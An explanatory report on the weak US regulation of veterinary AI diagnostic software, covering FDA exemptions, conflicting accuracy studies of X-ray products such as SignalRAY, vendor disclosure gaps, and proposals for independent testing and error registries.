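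A company that sells one program for both people and dogs would have to register, get clearance for the human use and report serious malfunctions. The eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* exempts makers of veterinary devices from registration only if the devices are "to be used solely for veterinary purposes." The rules for human devices would also benefit dogs indirectly. For example, the company would probably have to report a software fault that first appeared at a veterinary clinic if it could seriously harm a person if it happened again.

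The Center for Veterinary Medicine also passes on recall notices for human devices that clinics may be using. The notices on the FDA's *Animal Medical Devices* page include software corrections for infusion pumps and a recall of glucose sensors that gave falsely high readings. Veterinarians would not learn through these notices about a fault in a program made only for dogs.

### The drug needs approval, but the diagnosis does not

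If the program finds an enlarged heart, the veterinarian may prescribe a heart drug. That drug generally needs FDA approval for use in animals, although some drugs can qualify for conditional approval or be listed on a special index. A new animal drug sold without one of these permissions is considered adulterated under the law, even if it works well.

Venable warns companies that claims about disease can turn a device into a drug, but this is hard to imagine for software, which has no chemical action.

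A veterinarian can therefore prescribe a heart disease drug to a dog on the advice of a program whose maker never had to prove that it can detect the disease, even though the drug's maker had to prove that the drug treats it in dogs.

### Is the lighter regime justified?

Lawyers usually explain the difference by saying that society accepts more risk for animals. Justin Coen, a partner at Venable, said in a webinar held by the firm that there is "a much greater tolerance for animal health risk". The firm presents the lack of review as a commercial advantage, since devices are among the fastest animal health products to bring to market. Canada makes the same distinction. According to the AAVSB, companies there need a license for most human devices but do not have to notify the government about devices only for animals.

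Requiring a full 510(k) for every species could leave many animals without such a tool. A company that wanted to sell its program for dogs, cats and horses might need a separate study for each, and the market for horse X-rays is small. Thompson, who wants stricter rules, accepts that identical requirements may not suit every animal device.

The strongest argument on the other side is that a wrong diagnosis can lead to euthanasia. Eli Cohen, a veterinary radiologist at NC State, points out in *Artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine raises ethical challenges* (2022) that veterinarians can end a patient's life for medical or financial reasons. Suppose clinics run the program on 200 old dogs with a cough, 10 of which have lung tumors. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags 9 dogs with tumors and 19 without, so about two-thirds of the flagged dogs don't have a tumor. A person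 with a suspicious X-ray would normally have more tests, but a dog owner who can't afford a CT scan might decide to have the dog euthanized.

Tod Drost, executive director of the American College of Veterinary Radiology, told the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) that pets should have protections similar to those for people. In AVMA's *Artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine*, he calls for "a neutral third party to provide checks and balances". Veterinary radiologists compete with AI software for work, so they have a stake in how it is checked, but they are also among the people best able to spot its mistakes.

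Thompson's thesis tried to measure the danger by rating nine types of animal device, from surgical gloves to pacemakers, and found medium or high risk for all of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Thompson treated severity as high whenever the rules for human devices did not apply, which left little room for a low rating, and because none of the nine was software.

### Proposals, and what the center has said about AI

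Thompson's first recommendation was compulsory reporting of harm from animal devices, to show which ones cause the most trouble. Later recommendations included an inventory of devices on the market, a study of how user fees would affect their availability, and premarket clearance. That order makes sense for AI as well. Listing a product and passing on complaints would cost a company little, and the results would show whether full review is worth the expense, although errors that nobody notices would still go unreported.

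An officer at the Center for Veterinary Medicine told Thompson in March 2012 that the FDA was evaluating how it regulates animal devices. In August 2026, makers of purely veterinary devices were still exempt from registration.

The center has written about AI mostly as a tool for its own staff and for drug companies. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in veterinary medicine* (Duggirala, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the center's projects. One model uses a bacterium's genome to predict how much of an antibiotic is needed to stop the bacterium from growing. For *Salmonella*, about 97% of the predictions were between half and twice the laboratory result. The center is also exploring AI for sorting the more than 100,000 reports of drug reactions and product problems it receives each year, and for answering companies' questions about animal drugs, food and devices.

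For AI in drug development, Duggirala and colleagues write that the center expects people to oversee the models at every stage, with good data, thorough records and checks for drift. A company could sensibly apply the same principles to a program that reads dogs' X-rays, but the article does not propose requiring this. The article gives its authors' views, not official policy, and invites veterinary researchers, companies and other regulators to contact the center to discuss best practices.

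## Who checks whether veterinary AI works, and what have they found?

No US agency checks veterinary AI before clinics use it. University researchers have tested some of the software that reads X-rays, and their conclusions conflict. One team found that a widely used program was almost as accurate as the best veterinary radiologist in the study. Another team tested six products and judged none suitable for clinical use. Professional bodies can only give advice about these products, and state licensing boards have legal power over veterinarians but not over software companies.

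### What clinics use, and how many use it

SignalRAY, from the Dallas company SignalPET, is a widely used product. A veterinarian uploads a set of X-rays, and the program marks each possible finding as normal or abnormal. It uses only the images, not the animal's symptoms, and does not suggest which diseases could explain the findings. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training images came from more than 3,000 veterinary practices.

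In October 2025, eight companies worldwide sold software for reviewing X-rays, according to Nolen's *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine*. Some products give yes-or-no answers and others write a full report. RadAnalyzer, which began as a student project at Texas A&M, measures the size of a dog's heart so a veterinarian can track it over time.

Other products examine blood, urine or cell samples. Zoetis and Idexx, for example, sell analyzers that photograph a sample and use AI to identify the cells in it. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making* recommends that board-certified pathologists help develop software for cell samples and that radiologists help develop software for X-rays.

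Most clinical AI products for veterinarians work with text rather than images. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) found 71 clinical products on the North American market in November 2025. Of these, 47 wrote or summarized text, such as exam notes, and 19 analyzed images.

Survey estimates of how many clinics use AI vary. In a January 2026 survey of 673 veterinary workers and students in the US and Canada, 25% said their workplace used it, according to ClinicShift's *85% of vet workers don't think AI will replace radiologists*. A survey by the software company Instinct Science found that 48% of general practices used it, according to MyChesCo's *Instinct Science Surveys Show AI Adoption, Staffing Strains in Vet Care*. The highest figure, 83.7%, comes from Digitail's *Veterinary AI Use Reaches 83.7%* (2026). Digitail, which sells AI-based practice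 software, did the study with the American Animal Hospital Association (AAHA).

An earlier survey by the same two organizations found that 39.2% of respondents used AI tools, according to GlobalPETS (*Almost 40% of vets are using AI tools*). Use has probably grown since then, but Today's Veterinary Business reports that the earlier survey drew on AAHA members and Digitail's own clients, who may be keener on software than the average veterinarian.

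The two highest figures count AI of any kind, so they give little information about X-ray software. Ndiaye and colleagues report that about 5% of US practices and more than 2,300 clinics worldwide use SignalRAY.

### One favorable study and one unfavorable one

Ndiaye and colleagues ran 50 sets of X-rays, 40 from dogs and 10 from cats, through SignalRAY in July 2022. Eleven board-certified veterinary radiologists each read about half of the sets. The researchers counted a finding as truly abnormal if at least half of its readers, including the software, called it abnormal.

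| | SignalRAY | Median radiologist | Range among radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 87.5% | 82.2% to 91.0% |
| Sensitivity | 68.8% | 82.4% | 64.3% to 94.8% |
| Specificity | 94.4% | 88.3% | 79.8% to 93.6% |

The researchers concluded that the software performs almost as well as the best radiologist. That is true of its accuracy, but accuracy depends heavily on the share of findings that are abnormal, which was only 16% here. At that rate, the software would miss 50 abnormalities and raise 47 false alarms in 1,000 findings, while a radiologist with the median sensitivity and specificity would miss 28 and raise 98. The software would make fewer mistakes in total but miss nearly twice as many abnormalities. If half the findings were abnormal, the radiologist would make fewer mistakes, about 147 compared with the software's 184.

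In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on the study, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object that the software helped set the reference standard it was judged against. Suppose the software and two of five radiologists reported a mass. The mass would count as real because it had three votes out of six, and the software would get credit for finding it. Without the software's vote, only two of five votes would have been for a mass, and the software's answer would have counted as a false alarm.

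The commentary also points out that the study counted harmless abnormalities as abnormal. Radiologists often leave these out of their reports, and the study would have scored each omission as a miss, which could have made the radiologists look less accurate than they are. The statistical tests also treated more than 16,000 findings as independent, although they came from only 50 sets of X-rays, so small differences may look more certain than they are.

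The unfavorable study used a better reference standard. In *Pilot study*, Ma, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) took abdominal X-rays of 53 dogs from general practices and sent them to six commercial platforms in late 2024. The researchers had confirmed each diagnosis by surgery, autopsy, another kind of scan, a cell sample or the dog's response to treatment.

| | Ndiaye and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
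|---|---|---|
| Products | SignalRAY | Six platforms |
| Animals | 40 dogs and 10 cats | 53 dogs |
| Part of the body | Chest, abdomen, bones and joints | Abdomen |
| Reference standard | Majority of readers, including the software | Confirmed diagnosis |
| Sensitivity for individual findings | 68.8% | 28% to 78% |
| Researchers' conclusion | Reliable, but needs human input | None suitable for clinical use |

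The platforms detected between 23% and 69% of small intestine blockages, which can kill a dog within days. Those percentages are consistent with a group of as few as 13 affected dogs, of which the worst platform would have caught three and the best nine, so a larger test could easily change the ranking. False alarms were also common, and only 54% of the best platform's reported findings were right.

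This study has the opposite imbalance to the SignalRAY study, because 51 of its 53 dogs had a disease. A program that called every dog ill would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the platforms. With only two healthy dogs, the study also can't show how often the software would wrongly report disease in a healthy dog.

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements, since SignalRAY's sensitivity falls within the range for the six platforms. Ndiaye and colleagues compared the software with radiologists, who also miss things, while Ma and colleagues asked whether such software was good enough to use. Both questions are reasonable, but for a vomiting dog at a clinic with no radiologist, the study by Ma and colleagues is the better guide because it used general-practice X-rays and confirmed diagnoses. Ma, Faulkner and Joslyn also wrote the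 commentary on the SignalRAY study with a fourth author, so the two main criticisms of these products come from largely the same people. Another team should repeat the test with more dogs.

Software for chest X-rays has done better in some narrower tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* describes Yoon and colleagues' neural networks for detecting abnormalities of the heart's outline, the lungs, the center of the chest and the space around the lungs. Accuracy ranged from 92.9% to 96.9%, and sensitivity from 92.1% to 100%. These were research models, so a clinic can't assume that a commercial program will match them.

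The same review describes a test of Vetology's software for detecting fluid in the lungs caused by heart failure. The researchers left out 19 of the 500 images for technical reasons. Some of the platforms in Ma's study also rejected images, in 11 of the 318 submissions. Rejecting a bad X-ray is sensible, but the clinic then gets no answer for that patient, so it should ask how often this happens.

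### Why animal software is harder to test

Dogs vary far more in shape than people do. AAVSB gives the example of a program that finds several diseases in a healthy English bulldog because it was not trained on skull X-rays from a wide range of breeds. It also describes a hypothetical health monitor for goats, trained on a breed that stiffens and falls over when startled. The monitor would classify collapsing as normal and might raise no alarm when a sick goat collapsed.

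Testing each group separately takes a lot of animals. A company that wanted to test its software on 100 dogs with enlarged hearts in each of five size groups would need 500 such dogs, plus a separate set of cats. The SignalRAY study had ten cats in total, too few to give a useful estimate of how well the software works on cats.

There are also few specialists to label the images. The American and European veterinary radiology organizations have fewer than 2,000 members between them, according to Ndiaye and colleagues. This shortage makes the software attractive to clinics but also leaves fewer people to check it.

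Owners usually pay for tests themselves, so many animals never get the biopsy or CT scan that would confirm a diagnosis. Researchers can still find confirmed cases. *Investigation of the Accuracy and Contributing Factors of AI‐Based Diagnosis* used tissue diagnoses to test Vetology's software for a cancer of the urinary tract, with 185 sets of X-rays from dogs that had the cancer and 180 from dogs that did not. In *Pilot study*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) had heart ultrasounds for all 792 dog X-rays they used to develop and test a model for an enlarged heart chamber. But animals that get a biopsy or ultrasound may differ from those a clinic usually sees.

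General practices also make more mistakes than teaching hospitals in positioning the animal and taking the X-ray. Ma, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) note in *Effect of Radiographic Technique in Abdominal Radiography* that nobody had published the effect of such errors, so companies' advertised figures may be too high.

Test results go out of date as the software is updated. SignalPET updates its software continuously without version numbers, so a veterinarian can't tell how much today's program differs from the one Ndiaye and colleagues tested in 2022, though it may well be better. Vetology's *Fresh and refreshed canine abdomen classifiers now out* describes retraining based on client feedback. That should help with errors that clients notice, but veterinarians can't report a missed tumor if they don't know the software missed it.

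### What companies disclose

Without an FDA summary, a clinic has to rely on what the company chooses to publish. Brundage searched the public websites of the 71 products for 25 facts, such as the number of training images, the sensitivity and the situations in which the software fails. The companies gave 6.4% of these facts on average, and none for 45 of the products.

Makers of imaging software did better than the rest. Seven of the 19 provided evidence of accuracy and three gave confidence intervals, but none disclosed the breeds, ages and sexes of the animals in its training data. Brundage also warns that a company may cite a good study of one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, while selling software that looks for dozens.

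The audit counted only publicly available information, and one person did all the scoring. Some companies may share more with customers who ask. Still, the result is worse than for human devices, where about a quarter of the 691 FDA summaries in the earlier review reported sensitivity.

### When euthanasia hides the error

An owner may choose euthanasia because of a wrong reading, and unless someone pays for an autopsy, nobody will find out that the reading was wrong.

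This can also make the software look better than it is. In the earlier example of old dogs with a cough, the program flagged 28 for lung tumors, and 9 of them had one. Suppose the owners of 8 flagged dogs choose euthanasia without further tests, and 6 of those 8 had no tumor. The clinic records "lung tumor" for all 8.

| | Dogs flagged | With a tumor | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
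| In truth | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| According to the clinic's records | 28 | 15 | 54% |

If the company later used those records to test or retrain the software, it would treat six wrong alerts as right. Autopsies on even a sample of these dogs would help correct the figure, as long as the owners agreed and someone else paid.

### Who can act?

| | What they can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges of veterinary imaging | Nothing from software companies | Can only advise |
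| American Veterinary Medical Association | Nothing from software companies | Can only advise |
| State licensing boards | Professional standards from veterinarians | Mostly act after a complaint |
| Courts | Compensation | An owner has to sue and prove harm |
| Clinics | Whatever terms a company will accept | A small clinic has little influence |

The American College of Veterinary Radiology (ACVR) and its European counterpart have taken the firmest position. In a joint statement on ACVR's *Artificial Intelligence* page, they advise against using any system unless its maker protects patient data, explains how it trained and tested the software, and allows monitoring after sale. They add that no commercial imaging product meets these standards, so, taken literally, they advise against using any of them. However, the colleges also support developing AI and want a qualified veterinary professional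 to check its output.

They consider board-certified radiologists best suited to evaluate diagnostic software. That makes medical sense but is hard to arrange in practice, because clinics often buy the software when they can't easily reach a radiologist. A general practitioner can review the output but may not be able to spot its mistakes. In the January 2026 survey that ClinicShift describes, 90.5% of respondents had little or no formal training in AI.

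The American Veterinary Medical Association has set up a task force to develop resources for practices. It first met in September 2025. In mid-2026, Germinder's *From Guidelines to Practice* still described the guidance as evolving.

State boards can act against a veterinarian's license, but they have no clear way to make a company fix its software or warn other clinics. Suppose the software marks a vomiting dog's X-ray as normal, the veterinarian sends the dog home, and it dies of a blocked intestine. If the owner complains, the board would ask whether the veterinarian used sound professional judgment. AAVSB compares AI to a scalpel, since state practice laws cover how a veterinarian uses the tool but not the tool itself.

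AAVSB's recommendations to boards and veterinarians go further than most current practice. It wants veterinarians to get the owner's written consent each time AI plays a part in a medical decision, and to offer an option that involves only people. It also advises them to avoid products without readily available performance data, while acknowledging that companies don't usually provide it. These recommendations become binding only where a board or a state law adopts them. About half of the boards in North America also regulate veterinary facilities, so those that carry out inspections could ask about AI before anything goes wrong.

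Boards have even less power over a chatbot that diagnoses pets for their owners. AAVSB admits that such chatbots are hard to regulate without federal oversight, because there may be no licensed veterinarian for a board to discipline.

How a court would rule is less clear. AAVSB tells veterinarians that responsibility for AI errors falls solely on them and their facility. The imaging colleges say that legal responsibility is undecided, but that veterinarians will probably bear some of it. An owner could also try to sue the company, but most US states treat pets as property, which often limits damages to less than the cost of a lawsuit.

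Brundage considers this unfair because a radiologist who gives a second opinion shares responsibility for it, while a software company may not. Avoiding AI might not protect veterinarians forever, either. AAVSB suggests that if consulting AI becomes common, failing to do so could fall below the standard of care.

### Could voluntary testing work?

The imaging colleges want unbiased third parties to evaluate AI tools. Brundage proposes a standard model card for veterinary products that would list the animals in the training data, the results of outside tests and the known failures. Brundage also proposes an independent body that would verify a company's claims before accrediting its product. VetSurgeon's *Teleradiology provider calls for stringent self-regulation of diagnostic imaging AI* reports that VetCT, which sells readings by human radiologists, wants AI companies to hold themselves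 to the highest standards. VetCT has a commercial interest in how clinics see these competitors, though self-regulation is a mild thing to ask of them.

A shared registry of errors would also help; AAVSB notes that none exists. If 50 clinics each noticed one missed bowel obstruction, no clinic would have reason to suspect a pattern, but a registry might reveal one. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many X-rays the software had read.

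The main objection to independent testing is its cost. If a test cost $230,000, that would be $100 per clinic for a product used in 2,300 clinics, but $4,600 per clinic for a program that reads horse X-rays and is used in only 50. The company might drop the horse X-ray program rather than pay for the test. AAVSB also warns that too many rules could hold back innovations that improve care.

This is a good argument against requiring a large trial for every species, but a weak one against disclosure. A company that has trained a model already has the images, and usually some record of the animals they came from, so publishing the number of cats would cost little. Companies could also share the cost of testing. Ma and colleagues used one set of 53 dogs to test six platforms, and a university could do the same with a larger set if it kept the images secret so that nobody could train on them.

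A voluntary scheme would still attract mainly the companies that expect to do well. Nolen reports that the ACVR's AI committee has not endorsed any X-ray software, even though one of its members, John Craig, runs a company that makes such software. Large hospital chains could put more pressure on sellers by refusing to buy products that had not been tested by an outside party, and smaller clinics could then use the published results.
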